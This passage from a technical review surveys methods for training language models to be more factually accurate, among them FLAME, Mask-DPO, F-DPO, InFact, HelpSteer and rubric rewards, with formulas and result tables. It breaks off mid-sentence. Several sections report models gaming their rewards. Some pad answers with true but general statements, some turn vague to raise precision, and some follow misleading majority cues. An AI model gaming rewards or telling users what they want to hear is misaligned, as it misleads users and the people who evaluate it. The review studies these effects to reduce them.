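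Training for accuracy also changed the tone. Tian and colleagues noticed simpler, more direct sentences and fewer casual phrases. GPT-4 rated the tuned model's answer less conversational than the SFT model's in 31 of 40 cases for Llama 1 and 21 of 32 for Llama 2, although the second result could be due to chance. The reward did not measure tone. Perhaps the more conversational samples contained more errors, so training against errors also discouraged that style. This would be the reverse of the effect Ibrahim and colleagues found, in which training for warmth reduced accuracy.

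### How more accurate examples can do harm

Retrieval, which lets a model consult relevant documents while it writes, looks like an even better source of winning answers. Lin, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *FLAME*, tried it in a pilot study with the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2. With retrieval, the model's biographies scored 55.4% on FActScore, the measure of factual precision, against 39.1% without it. The researchers trained the model on biographies of 500 people and tested it, without retrieval, on 183:

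| Training | FActScore | True claims | False claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 39.1% | 14.4 | 22.0 |
| SFT on the model's own answers | 37.9% | 13.4 | 21.8 |
| SFT on retrieval-backed answers | 35.7% | 13.5 | 23.7 |
| DPO on the model's own answers, ranked by FActScore | 41.6% | 15.4 | 20.7 |
| DPO with retrieval-backed winners and the model's own answers as losers | 23.5% | 12.7 | 34.9 |

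Training on the pairs with the more accurate winners produced by far the least accurate model. Lin and colleagues suspect that the retrieved facts were new to the model. If a winning biography gives a little-known politician's exact date of birth and school, the model may memorize these details, but they don't help it write about anyone else. It can still carry over the pattern of giving exact dates and schools, which it has to make up for people it has learned little about. An answer that the model wrote unaided is more likely to contain facts it has already learned, so DPO can train it to favor those facts over its guesses.

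Later work supports this explanation. *The Curious Case of Factuality Finetuning* (2025) compares training data from different sources, filtered in different ways, and finds that models fabricate the least when trained on claims they treat as true.

However, the harmful pairs had another flaw. Every winner came from the model with retrieval and every loser from the model without it, so DPO could also teach any other difference between the two, such as length. Gu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Mask-DPO*, ran tests that help to separate the explanations. They trained Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters on questions about many topics and measured the share of correct sentences in its answers:

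| Source of the preference pairs | Correct sentences |
|---|---|
| No training | 49.2% |
| Both answers from Llama 3.1 | 77.5% |
| Both answers from another model, InternLM2 | 59.4% |
| Both from Llama 3.1, but only the winner written with a reference document | 39.4% |

Training on InternLM2's answers improved Llama's accuracy, even though the answers probably contained some facts that Llama did not know. Accuracy fell when only the preferred answers were written with the help of a document, and the tuned model then wrote more than twice as many sentences as before. Unfamiliar facts may therefore explain why another model's answers helped less, while the unequal access to a document explains much of the harm. A developer can avoid both problems by sampling both answers in each pair from the model being trained, with the same prompt.

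### Adding accuracy to general training

Chatbots have to tell stories and give advice as well as write factual text such as biographies, so in their main experiment Lin and colleagues added accuracy as a goal to a general training process for Llama 2 with 70 billion parameters. In the standard version of this process, SFT used 3,200 answers written by people. The model then wrote several answers to each prompt in a larger set and rated from 1 to 5 how well each answer followed the instructions. DPO trained it to prefer its higher-rated answers.

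The researchers changed both stages, but only for prompts that call for facts. A language model sorted the prompts, separating "Please give me a brief history of coffee" from "Tell me a story about a pig who goes to the moon". For factual prompts, they ran SFT on the base model's own answers instead of human-written ones, to avoid teaching the model unfamiliar facts.

At the DPO stage, the researchers kept the ordinary preference pairs and added pairs about accuracy. A separate reward model with access to retrieval checked four answers to each factual prompt. The researchers then paired the most precise answer, as the winner, with the least precise, as the loser. They discarded a pair if the two answers' ratings for instruction following differed by more than 0.5 points. Otherwise, a pair whose more accurate answer ignored half of the request, for example, could also have taught the model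 to ignore requests.

The table compares the versions. The win rate is against the standard model on 805 general prompts, with GPT-4 Turbo as the judge. The other columns show results on biographies.

| SFT answers to factual prompts | DPO pairs | Win rate | FActScore | True claims | False claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | None | 27.1% | 44.7% | 21.1 | 26.8 |
| Human | Instruction following (standard) | 50.0% | 42.3% | 24.6 | 35.0 |
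| Human | Accuracy | 40.8% | 47.1% | 19.8 | 23.9 |
| Human | Both | 51.7% | 44.9% | 23.7 | 30.3 |
| Model's own | Instruction following | 50.4% | 46.3% | 24.0 | 28.7 |
| Model's own | Both (full method) | 51.2% | 47.9% | 25.9 | 28.5 |

Training only for instruction following greatly raised the answers' win rate with the judge, but it lowered precision by 2.4 points and made the biographies 22% longer, with eight more false claims in each. Training only for accuracy raised precision by 2.4 points, but the win rate was 9 points lower than after training for instruction following.

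The full method scored 5.6 points higher on FActScore than the standard process, and its biographies contained more true claims and fewer false ones. Precision also rose by 6 to 7 points on two broader sets of factual prompts. An LLM judge gave the full method a win rate of 51.2% against the standard process, effectively a tie, so accuracy improved without any loss in overall quality by that measure. A win rate cannot show whether the tone stayed the same.

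Most of the improvement came from the change to SFT, which raised precision from 42.3% to 46.3% even without the accuracy pairs. The base model, given a few example biographies to imitate, scored 53.1%, higher than any of the tuned versions. So the method mainly prevented some of the loss of precision that the standard process causes.

Sorting the prompts was important. When the researchers added accuracy pairs for every prompt, including requests for stories, precision rose from 45.0% to 46.8%, but the win rate fell from 51.7% to 46.8%. Keeping the two rewards separate mattered less, since choosing the pairs by a weighted sum of both gave almost the same precision and a win rate of 50.1%. A single score can therefore serve both goals if it directly includes a fact check.

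### Learning from single sentences

Gu and colleagues designed Mask-DPO to solve the problem of the false claim about Yale. A trained annotator model labels every sentence in both answers as correct or incorrect. The loss then leaves out incorrect sentences in the winner and correct ones in the loser:

$$-\log \sigma\!\left(\beta\sum_{i \in \text{correct}(y_w)} \log\frac{\pi(s_i \mid x, s_{<i})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(s_i \mid x, s_{<i})} \;-\; \beta\sum_{j \in \text{incorrect}(y_l)} \log\frac{\pi(s_j \mid x, s_{<j})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(s_j \mid x, s_{<j})}\right)$$

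Here $s_i$ is a sentence and $s_{<i}$ is everything before it in the answer. The coefficient $\beta$ is defined as in DPO papers, which makes it the reciprocal of the $\beta$ in earlier sections. Ordinary DPO has the same form but sums over all the sentences. In the example, Mask-DPO raises the probability of the first two sentences of answer A and lowers that of the last two sentences of answer B. It leaves out the sentence about Yale in A and the one about Paris in B.

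The training set had 8,046 questions, with 32 sampled answers to each. The first two columns below cover 177 test questions on other topics:

| Llama 3.1, 8 billion parameters | Correct sentences | FActScore | FActScore on biographies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untuned | 49.2% | 19.4% | 30.3% |
| DPO on answers ranked by FActScore | 56.8% | 22.7% | 38.0% |
| DPO on answers ranked by the annotator | 68.4% | 23.4% | – |
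| Mask-DPO | 77.5% | 25.6% | 39.4% |

On the first measure, the tuned 8-billion-parameter model scored far higher than the untuned 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1, which scored 53.4%. But the annotator that graded these answers had also labelled the training data. It also counts a sentence with no factual content as correct, so an introductory line such as "Here are some key facts" raises the score. FActScore is the better test, and it shows a gain of 6 points instead of 28. Leaving out the misleading sentences accounts for about 2 of those 6 points.

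The effects on other skills were mixed. Scores rose from 84.9% to 86.2% on school mathematics and from 26.8% to 31.8% on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions. They fell from 52.7% to 47.7% on MATH, which has harder mathematics problems, and by 1 to 2 points on two coding tests. Gu and colleagues did not measure tone or helpfulness. They measured writing quality by how well GPT-2, an older language model, could predict the text, which is weak evidence of whether a reader would like it.

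### Correcting ordinary preference data

Developers who already have ordinary preference data can correct it instead of building new pairs. Chaduvula, Radwan and colleagues (2026) did this in *Reducing Hallucinations in LLMs via Factuality-Aware Preference Learning*, using a method they call F-DPO. They had GPT-4o-mini label each answer in a public preference dataset as factual or not, then swapped the winner and loser only in pairs where the winner was not factual and the loser was.

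In the coughing example, raters who miss the error prefer the warm, wrong answer to the plain, right one. F-DPO would reverse that pair because it ranks answers by accuracy first and uses the original preference only when accuracy is equal. It would keep the raters' preference for the warm, right answer over the plain, right one, so a model could still learn warmth from the data.

F-DPO also gives more weight to pairs in which only the winner is factual. Let $m$ be the amount by which training has increased the winner's log-probability relative to the loser's. The loss for a pair is

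$$-\log \sigma\big(\beta\,(m - \lambda\,\Delta h)\big)$$

where $\beta$ is again the coefficient as DPO papers define it, and $\Delta h$ is 1 for these pairs and 0 for the rest. In ordinary DPO, a pair loses influence as $m$ grows. Subtracting $\lambda$, which the researchers set to 100, delays this, so that the model continues to learn from the difference in accuracy.

They trained seven models on about 45,000 pairs, including some with errors that a language model had inserted. GPT-4o-mini then rated the factuality of each model's answers from 0 to 10. The table shows how many scored below 5:

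| Model | Untuned | Ordinary DPO | F-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B | 7.2% | 8.0% | 0.8% |
| Qwen3-8B | 42.4% | 30.2% | 8.4% |
| Qwen2-7B | 18.2% | 23.8% | 8.2% |
| Llama-3-8B | 25.8% | 29.0% | 15.4% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 43.2% | 40.0% | 30.0% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 7.2% | 9.2% | 6.8% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 9.8% | 14.2% | 11.6% |

Ordinary DPO made five of the seven models less factual. F-DPO did better than ordinary DPO for all seven models and better than no training for six. For Qwen2.5-14B, swapping the pairs alone reduced the rate from 8.0% to 3.6%, and the extra weight alone reduced it to 3.2%.

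These figures may exaggerate the difference. The researchers balanced the types of pair before swapping any, so the data for ordinary DPO may have contained more false winners than the original dataset. The judge also used a broad definition of factuality, giving 1 out of 10 to a guide to arranging a divorce without alerting lawyers or the authorities because the guide promoted illegal behaviour. Some of the improvement may therefore come from more refusals of harmful requests. The multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA avoids this problem because it is scored against an answer key. On that test, Qwen2.5-14B scored 50.0% before training, 47.2% after ordinary DPO and 58.5% after F-DPO.

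Training for accuracy did not generally make the models less helpful. On prompts like those in the training data, GPT-4o-mini rated all seven models more helpful after F-DPO than before, and more helpful than after ordinary DPO. One reason may be that the labels treated vague or incomplete answers as not factual, so the training did not reward evasive answers. On AlpacaEval, a separate set of general requests, helpfulness hardly changed in five models, rose in the smallest, and fell from 8.21 to 8.00 in Qwen3-8B. Chaduvula and colleagues describe this drop as a trade-off with accuracy, but Qwen3-8B's factuality rating on the same prompts also fell, from 8.48 to 8.33.

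### Precision at the expense of detail

A model can increase its precision simply by saying less. Suppose $S$ of the $T$ claims in an answer are true, and the model could add one more that has a probability $p$ of being true. On average, the new claim raises precision only if

$$\frac{S+p}{T+1} > \frac{S}{T}, \quad\text{that is, if}\quad p > \frac{S}{T}$$

A model with a precision of 80% should therefore leave out a claim to which it assigns a 70% probability, even if the reader would want to know it. At the extreme, this reward favours an answer with only the safest claim.

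Mask-DPO shows the effect. In biographies, it removed more than half of the false claims but also 28% of the true ones. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (2026), a comparison of several such methods, uses a measure that takes account of lost detail. It chooses a number $K$ of true claims that a good answer should contain and defines recall as

$$R_K = \min\left(1, \frac{S}{K}\right)$$

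F1@K is then the harmonic mean of precision and recall. The last two columns below apply this formula to the average results that Gu and colleagues report for biographies, so they are approximate:

| Llama 3.1, 8 billion parameters | True claims | False claims | FActScore | F1@12 | F1@20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untuned | 16.8 | 31.6 | 30.3% | 0.46 | 0.45 |
| DPO on answers ranked by FActScore | 15.9 | 24.0 | 38.0% | 0.55 | 0.51 |
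| Mask-DPO | 12.2 | 15.2 | 39.4% | 0.57 | 0.48 |

For a reader who wants 12 facts, Mask-DPO is slightly better than the older method. For one who wants 20, it is worse.

The tuned model can also become vague. The untuned Llama's answer about the hei-tiki, a Māori pendant, mentioned that people carve it from greenstone and that women traditionally wore it. After Mask-DPO, the model's list of key facts left out both points and described the pendant's exact purpose as "not well-documented", although the reference text calls the pendant a fertility symbol.

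A model should often say less when it does not know much about a subject. The standard model in Lin and colleagues' study invented a good deal about Marianne McAndrew, a little-known actor. The model trained with their full method wrote only a short biography of her, but it still wrote a detailed and mostly correct one of the better-known actor Ji Sung. Greater precision does not have to mean less information. In the main experiments of both Lin and colleagues and Tian and colleagues, the average number of true claims in biographies rose while the number of false ones fell.

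Another solution is to reward detail directly. *InFact* (Cohen, Biswas and de Melo, 2025) used questions with several correct answers that vary in how specific they are. For example, "Where was Barack Obama born?" can be answered with the United States, Honolulu or the Kapiolani Medical Center. A correct answer at level $j$, where level 1 is the most specific, earns $1/\sqrt{j}$, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer earns −1. The hospital is worth 1 point, the city 0.71 and the country 0.58. Naming the hospital with probability $p$ of being right earns $2p-1$ on average, so a model that is certain of the country should name the hospital only if it is at least 79% sure of it.

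The researchers first used SFT to teach each model to give a more specific answer when it was right and to say "I don't know" when it was wrong. They then ran DPO, using the reward to rank the responses. On one test of specificity, Llama 3.1 8B's score rose from 53.4 to 64.2 and its accuracy from 61.1% to 74.8%.

On TriviaQA, the model's accuracy on the questions it attempted rose from 53.5% to 70.1%. But it declined about a third of the questions, so the share of all questions it answered correctly fell from 53.5% to 47.2%. The share it answered wrongly fell much more, from 46.5% to about 20%. Whether this is an improvement depends on how much worse a wrong answer is than no answer.

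Rewarding detail may also bring back a preference for length. Cohen and colleagues examined 200 of the tuned models' mistakes and found that in 13% the answer was much longer than the original model's. They suspect the models learned to treat length as a sign of being informative.

Two newer approaches make the trade-off between detail and accuracy explicit. *Think Through Uncertainty* (2026) uses a reward for online reinforcement learning that counts the true claims in an answer and subtracts a fixed penalty for every claim, true or false, so an extra claim raises the expected reward whenever its chance of being true exceeds the penalty. *Factuality on Demand* (2026) describes a model that lets the user set the required share of correct facts and drops its least certain details to meet it. At the strictest setting, 23.6% of its answers contained only verified facts, while the comparison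 methods produced none.

### Transfer to new topics

Nobody can check every fact a chatbot might need, so this kind of training is useful only if it improves answers about subjects outside the training data. Most of the tests above covered new people or topics, but the questions were often similar to the training questions.

Gu and colleagues found that training on more topics helped, even with the same number of questions. One question on each of 2,682 topics raised the share of correct sentences to 69.0%, while three questions on each of 894 topics raised it to 65.0%. Training on topics close to those in the test also helped more than training on distant ones. The difference was 4.5 points when the researchers measured closeness using Llama's internal representations, but less than 1 point when they used another model's.

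They suggest that a model makes errors by confusing related topics, and that training on one topic helps the model distinguish it from the others. As further evidence that the training changes more than style, they had each model write up to 256 answers per question and kept the most accurate. The tuned model reached 94%, compared with 81% for the untuned one. This is not conclusive, because a model that has learned to avoid risky claims would also stay ahead.

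Transfer to a different kind of question is less reliable. Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Under-Alignment*, trained two chat models on about 2,700 pairs of biographies each, ranked by FActScore. They then tested the models on biographies of other people, open-ended requests on many subjects, short factual questions, and questions with a false premise. One of the last kind asks why Albert Einstein won the 1922 Nobel Prize in Physics, when his was the 1921 prize. These are the results before and after DPO:

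| Test | Llama 2, 7 billion | Llama 3, 8 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Biographies | 82.1 → 87.4% | 86.4 → 91.9% |
| Open-ended requests | 60.4 → 62.4% | 69.1 → 72.3% |
| Short factual questions | 68.1 → 65.1% | 74.3 → 70.2% |
| False premises | 23.0 → 36.2% | 82.9 → 56.0% |

Both models improved on biographies and slightly on other long answers, but became worse at short factual questions. On questions with false premises, Llama 3 lost 27 points, while the other model improved. A developer who tested Llama 3 only on biographies would have missed this loss.

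Yuan and colleagues attribute the poor transfer to "under-alignment", meaning that the training barely changes how the model answers unfamiliar kinds of question. They compared Llama 2's choice of words before and after training and found about three times as many changes in biographies as in open-ended answers. Under-alignment could explain the small gains on open-ended requests, but it cannot explain Llama 3's 27-point loss on false premises, because a model whose behaviour hardly changed would not have lost so much. Llama 3 may have learned from the biography prompts to answer every request as written, since none of those prompts contained a mistake to correct.

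To address this, they added about 2,000 pairs that each concern a single fact. They took claims from the biographies and repeatedly asked the model whether each was true. If its replies varied, they marked the correct reply as preferred and the incorrect one as rejected. After DPO with these pairs added, Llama 3 scored 77.3% on short factual questions, better than before any training, but its score on false premises recovered only to 67.3%.

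With three of the four other training methods, the added pairs raised the score on false premises to between 92% and 97%. Every question in that test has a false premise, so a model could score well by objecting to everything. These models did not object to everything, since they still answered between 73% and 77% of the short factual questions correctly.

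## Experiments that reward style and accuracy separately

Rewarding accuracy separately from other qualities can make a model more accurate without making its answers worse overall. In the clearest experiment, factual precision rose from 45% to 68%, and an LLM judge slightly preferred the new answers to the old ones. But that experiment rewarded relevance alongside accuracy, not warmth, and experiments that reward warmth together with checked facts are hard to find.

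### Ways to combine two rewards

Let $r_s$ be a reward for style and $r_a$ a reward for accuracy, each from its own source. The simplest combination is a weighted sum:

$$R(x,y) = w_s\, r_s(x,y) + w_a\, r_a(x,y)$$

In the coughing example, training with $\beta = 5$ on the choices of raters who missed 70% of errors cut the share of right answers from 75% to 49% when few answers were both warm and right. Suppose instead that raters judge only warmth, a perfect fact-checker judges accuracy, and the developer uses the weights the raters intended, 1 for warmth and 2 for accuracy. From the same starting mix, training raises the share of right answers above 99%, and two-thirds of all answers are both warm and right. The model still receives one number per answer, but a rater's failure to notice an error no longer lowers the reward for accuracy.

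Some developers already combine rewards in this way. *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (2026) lists Kimi k1.5, a Chinese model from 2025, whose reward gives explicit weights to automatic checks, a learned reward model and length.

A developer who would rather fix a level of accuracy than a rate of exchange can treat accuracy as a constraint:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}[r_s] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}[r_a] \ge c$$

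Training usually enforces a minimum average accuracy $c$ by adding $\lambda\,(\mathbb{E}[r_a] - c)$ to the objective, raising $\lambda$ while accuracy is below $c$ and lowering it when accuracy is above, so the weight is set automatically. The agreement penalty that Shapira and colleagues derived works similarly, with a limit on sycophancy in place of $c$. However, a constraint on average accuracy lets a model make more errors with sad users if it makes fewer with everyone else.

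It is also possible to train one copy of a model for style and another for accuracy, then average their parameters:

$$\theta = (1-\alpha)\,\theta_s + \alpha\,\theta_a$$

Changing $\alpha$ requires no further training, so a developer can try many mixtures with little computation. However, a model's behaviour does not change in proportion to its parameters, and a mixture can be worse than both originals. The method works best when the two copies start from the same model and stay fairly close to it.

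Finally, the weights can depend on the prompt:

$$R(x,y) = w_s(x)\, r_s(x,y) + w_a(x)\, r_a(x,y)$$

Lin and colleagues did something close to rewarding style and accuracy separately when they added preference pairs for accuracy only on factual prompts. Shi and colleagues applied the same idea to supervised fine-tuning (SFT) by choosing the tone according to the domain.

### The Pareto frontier

A model is on the Pareto frontier if no available alternative does better on one goal without doing worse on the other. Suppose a developer has three candidate models, with warmth and accuracy each scored out of 10. The last three columns give the weighted sum for different weights on accuracy, with the rest of the weight on warmth:

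| | Warmth | Accuracy | Weight 0.3 | Weight 0.5 | Weight 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 9 | 4 | **7.5** | 6.5 | 5.0 |
| Model 2 | 7 | 7 | 7.0 | **7.0** | 7.0 |
| Model 3 | 2 | 9 | 4.1 | 5.5 | **7.6** |

All three are on the frontier, and each has the highest weighted sum for some choice of weights. Now suppose Model 2 scores only 6 on both goals. It is still on the frontier, because Model 1 is less accurate and Model 3 is less warm. But its weighted sum is always 6, and for any choice of weights either Model 1 or Model 3 scores at least 6.08, so no weighted sum will select Model 2. Requiring an accuracy of at least 5 can select it, because it is the warmest model that meets that constraint.

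Using Model 1 for 58% of answers and Model 3 for the rest would average 6.06 for warmth and 6.10 for accuracy, slightly better than Model 2 on both, so missing Model 2 would not lower the average scores. But someone with one urgent question about a heart attack would get either a warm answer that is probably wrong or a cold one that is probably right, and might well prefer Model 2.

### Separate feedback on each kind of error

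An early experiment with separate rewards comes from Wu, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training*. They asked workers to mark errors in long answers that a model had written from supplied passages. Workers looked for irrelevant, repetitive or incoherent text, for claims that the passages did not support, and for missing information. The researchers trained a reward model for each kind of error and added up the results:

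$$R(x,y) = \sum_k w_k \sum_j r_k(x,y,j)$$

Here $k$ is the kind of error and $j$ is a piece of the answer: part of a sentence for relevance, a sentence for facts, and the whole answer for completeness.

An answer to the question "Does water boil quicker at high altitudes?" illustrates the advantage of separate rewards. The answer begins with the false claim that boiling takes longer there, then correctly explains that water boils at a lower temperature. An ordinary reward model might give the whole answer −0.35. With separate rewards, the false sentence gets −0.5 for accuracy, the true one gets +0.5, and both get +0.3 for relevance. Training can therefore discourage the error without discouraging the correct explanation.

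Wu and colleagues trained T5-large, a small model by current standards, with PPO. For comparison, they ran ordinary RLHF on pairwise preferences from the same workers. They kept the weights on facts and completeness at 0.5 and 0.3 and tried three weights for relevance:

| Training | Text free of relevance errors | Sentences free of factual errors | Completeness score |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 51.3% | 74.9% | −0.05 |
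| Ordinary RLHF | 48.2% | 78.1% | 0.10 |
| Separate rewards, relevance weight 0.4 | 63.7% | 76.0% | −0.23 |
| Separate rewards, relevance weight 0.3 | 51.3% | 81.6% | 0.14 |
| Separate rewards, relevance weight 0.2 | 42.5% | 86.0% | 0.24 |

None of the three models with separate rewards beats another on every measure, so changing the reward weights improves some measures at the expense of others. The model with a relevance weight of 0.3 beats ordinary RLHF on all three measures. These scores somewhat favour separate rewards because they come from the reward models used in training. However, human checks also found fewer factual errors with separate rewards than with ordinary RLHF. When people compared overall quality, they preferred the model with separate rewards in 30.5% of cases and the ordinary one in 24.5%, but with 200 answers that difference could be due to chance.

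Rewarding relevance more heavily made the model less accurate. Wu and colleagues suggest that the relevance reward discouraged the model from quoting the passages, which made answers shorter but gave the model more opportunity to make things up. When they removed the factual reward, the share of error-free sentences in answers to a separate set of questions fell to 64.0%, compared with 73.5% before any reinforcement learning. Rewards for other qualities can therefore unintentionally reduce accuracy.

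The separate judgments were also easier for reward models to learn. The reward model for completeness predicted workers' comparisons 70.9% of the time, compared with 57.2% for the one trained on overall preference. Marking errors took workers about six minutes per question, the same as comparing answers.

### Separate ratings of the whole answer

Raters can also score each quality of a whole answer separately. *HelpSteer* (2023) introduced a dataset that scores answers on helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. In *HelpSteer2*, Wang, Dong and colleagues (2024) collected a more careful version, for which about 1,000 people rated answers from 0 to 4 on each quality, with at least three people per answer.

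Helpfulness ratings correlated at 0.94 with correctness and 0.06 with verbosity. This suggests that trained and closely supervised raters can give accuracy far more weight than length. But the same people rated both helpfulness and correctness, and Hosking and colleagues found that raters have trouble separating accuracy from their general impression of an answer, so some may have called an answer correct because they found it helpful.

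The researchers trained a reward model to predict all five ratings, then combined three of them:

$$R = 0.65 \times \text{helpfulness} + 0.8 \times \text{correctness} + 0.45 \times \text{coherence}$$

These weights were chosen because they best separated good answers from bad ones on the prompts in RewardBench, a test of reward models. Verbosity and complexity had no weight, so an answer could not score well merely by being long.

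They then tuned a Llama 3 model with 70 billion parameters in several ways. MT-Bench is a set of two-part requests on which GPT-4 Turbo scores answers out of 10:

| Training | TruthfulQA | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | 60.3% | 7.96 |
| DPO on pairs ranked by helpfulness | 63.2% | 8.04 |
| Further DPO, pairs ranked by the weighted score | 63.3% | 8.09 |
| PPO, weighted score | 56.3% | 8.13 |
| SteerLM 2.0, after two rounds | 59.1% | 8.28 |

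PPO lowered the TruthfulQA score by 4 points even though correctness had the largest weight in its reward. DPO on helpfulness alone raised the TruthfulQA score by 3 points. Wang, Dong and colleagues suspect that PPO shifted the model away from multiple-choice questions, which were rare in its training prompts. The weighted reward score is unlikely to be the only cause, because the further round of DPO used it without lowering the TruthfulQA score. A reward for correctness may not preserve accuracy on kinds of questions that the training leaves out.

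SteerLM avoids the weighted sum. It trains the model to write an answer $y$ that would receive a chosen set of ratings $a$:

$$\pi(y \mid x, a) \propto \pi_{\text{SFT}}(y \mid x)\, P(a \mid x, y)$$

The developer can then ask for a correctness of 4 and a verbosity of 2, or let users set the verbosity themselves. This controls style directly, but asking for the highest correctness does not give the model facts it lacks. Neither dataset has a rating for warmth.

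### Precision, detail and relevance

Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, used online reinforcement learning to train Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters. The model reasons before it answers. A program called VeriScore then splits the answer into claims and has a language model compare each one with the results of a web search. With $F$ supported claims out of $T$, the reward is

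$$R = \frac{F}{T+1} + \lambda \log(1+F) + \mu\, \mathbb{1}[y \succ y_{\text{ref}}]$$

The reward has terms for precision, detail and relevance. For relevance, the new answer receives $\mu$ if the original Llama model judges it better than an answer that model wrote itself. A response in the wrong format receives −1.

In earlier experiments, rewarding precision alone led models to say less. The "+1" partly guards against this, because a response with one true claim scores only 0.5, while one with nine true claims scores 0.9. But the model could still score well by adding true facts about a related topic. When asked "Who is Leon Wildes?" in an early run, it replied that he is an immigration attorney, said that details of his work were not readily available, and then listed many correct facts about immigration law.

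The table gives averages over six sets of factual questions. The win rate is against the original model, with GPT-4o as the judge:

| Reward | Precision | Supported claims | Unsupported claims | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 45.0% | 23.5 | 22.1 | 50.0% |
| Precision | 69.7% | 30.0 | 10.1 | 43.5% |
| Precision and detail ($\lambda = 0.01$) | 74.5% | 38.3 | 10.5 | 36.9% |
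| Precision and relevance ($\mu = 0.1$) | 68.1% | 29.0 | 10.8 | 54.4% |
| All three ($\lambda = 0.01$, $\mu = 0.1$) | 67.1% | 32.8 | 12.8 | 51.8% |
| All three ($\lambda = 0.1$, $\mu = 0.1$) | 67.0% | 44.2 | 17.0 | 45.7% |

A developer who looked only at claims would choose to reward precision and detail, the combination that produced the answers the judge liked least. Chen and colleagues found that the model trained this way padded its answers with true but general statements. Adding a reward for relevance to the reward for precision raised the win rate by 11 points and lowered precision by less than 2 points. They present this version, which has no explicit reward for detail, as their main result. It still gives 23% more supported claims than the original model.

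Part of the gain came from an SFT stage before reinforcement learning. Training on the most precise of ten answers to each prompt raised precision to 55.9%, but cut the number of supported claims to 17.5. Reinforcement learning then added another 12 percentage points and restored the lost detail.

The researchers also compared their method with DPO, which reached similar precision (67.8%) but a win rate of only 37.8%. They built the DPO pairs without considering relevance, so it is fairer to compare DPO with online training on precision alone, which had a win rate of 43.5%. Most of their method's advantage over DPO therefore seems to come from the relevance reward.

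The researchers used different models for training and testing, so the gains do not depend on a single judge. But nobody checked the answers by hand, and the win rate does not measure whether they became warmer or colder.

### Resisting a misleading cue

A reward can also target the situation in which agreement and accuracy conflict. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Making Bias Non-Predictive*, added claims such as "90% of people choose X" to exam questions. The claim pointed to the right answer half of the time and to a wrong one the other half, so a model could gain nothing by following it. The reward had a small term for correct formatting, 1 point for a right answer, and a further term that depended on the claim:

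| | Right answer | Wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| **The claim is false** | $+\gamma_1$ | $-\gamma_1$ if it follows the claim |
| **The claim is true** | 0 | $-\gamma_2$ |

With two options per question, a model that always agreed with the claim would earn an average reward of $(1-\gamma_1)/2$, while one that always answered correctly would earn $1+\gamma_1/2$. Agreeing with a true claim earns no bonus, because one could teach the model to agree in general.

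These are the results for Qwen3 with 4 billion parameters, on subjects that were not in the training data:

| Training | No claim | True claim | False claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77.0% | 83.8% | 70.1% |
| SFT on correct reasoning | 82.0% | 85.2% | 80.5% |
| Reinforcement learning | 84.4% | 91.9% | 83.3% |

The model became better at resisting false claims and still accepted true ones. When trained only on false claims, the model instead changed its answer more often when the claim was true, apparently because it had learned to oppose the majority. Fein and colleagues had the same problem when they tried to remove a preference for agreement from reward models.

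Supervised fine-tuning did nearly as well as reinforcement learning here, but it lowered a smaller Qwen3 model's accuracy on questions without a claim from 84.3% to 52.1%, about the level of guessing. When the reward was for accuracy alone, without the extra term, the model was no better at ignoring false claims than before training.

The training also helped with some other cues. Accuracy rose from 45.9% to 85.0% when the prompt contained irrelevant information that favoured the wrong option, but only from 73.1% to 75.6% when it cited an expert. This is encouraging but indirect evidence about sycophancy, because Wang, Zhao and colleagues used claims about other people's opinions rather than the user's own belief, and multiple-choice questions rather than conversation. The reward did not depend on tone, so the experiment does not show whether the model would correct a worried user kindly.

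### Rewards for saying "I don't know"

An accuracy reward can also credit a model for declining to answer. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs $k$. A model that is right with probability $p$ should answer only if

$$p - k(1-p) > 0, \quad\text{that is, if}\quad p > \frac{k}{1+k}$$

If wrong answers carry no penalty, the model should always guess. With a penalty of $k = 1$ for wrong answers, which Cohen and colleagues used, it should answer only when it is more than 50% sure. With $k = 9$, that threshold rises to 90%. These thresholds work only if the model's confidence is well calibrated.

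Adding a style reward changes the threshold. If raters dislike expressions of doubt, so that "I don't know" loses $h$ points for style, the model should answer whenever

$$p > \frac{k-h}{1+k}$$

With $k = 1$ and $h = 0.5$, the threshold falls from 50% to 25%. A developer who combines the two rewards therefore has to check whether the style reward already penalizes doubt. All five reward models that Fein and colleagues audited penalized it.

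The reward that Chen and colleagues used gives a model little reason to decline to answer. A reply with no factual claims earns 0 for precision, the same as a reply in which every claim is false. A reply with one true claim and two false ones earns 0.25. Unless the relevance judge scores an honest refusal higher, the model does better by attempting an answer.

### Rubrics

A rubric is a list of criteria for judging an answer to a particular prompt. A language model usually checks the criteria one by one, and the reward is their weighted sum, which *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) writes as

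$$R(x,y) = \sum_{k} w_k\, s(c_k, x, y)$$

where $s$ is the score for criterion $c_k$. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) points out that checking an answer against a key is the special case with one criterion. A rubric can therefore include facts and tone together. For the worried user, it might give 5 points for saying that coughing does not stop a heart attack, 3 for advising an ambulance and 2 for acknowledging the user's concern. The warm and right answer would score 10, the plain and right one 8, the warm and wrong one 2, and the plain and wrong one 0.

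Training may still improve the easier criteria first. *Autorubric* (2026) reports a small experiment on prompts with about seven expert-written criteria each. After training, the average score on 81 validation prompts rose from 0.756 to 0.795, and the number of answers meeting every criterion rose from 21 to 30. Criteria for style, phrasing and format improved the most, while some content and factual criteria remained unmet. The researchers used the same 81 prompts to decide when to stop training, so the true gain may be smaller.

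Weights alone may not prevent this, since a model can add a sympathetic sentence to any answer but cannot always supply a missing fact. A stricter rubric can make some failures cancel the credit for everything else. *V-Rubrics* (2026) does this for questions about images. The reward is normally

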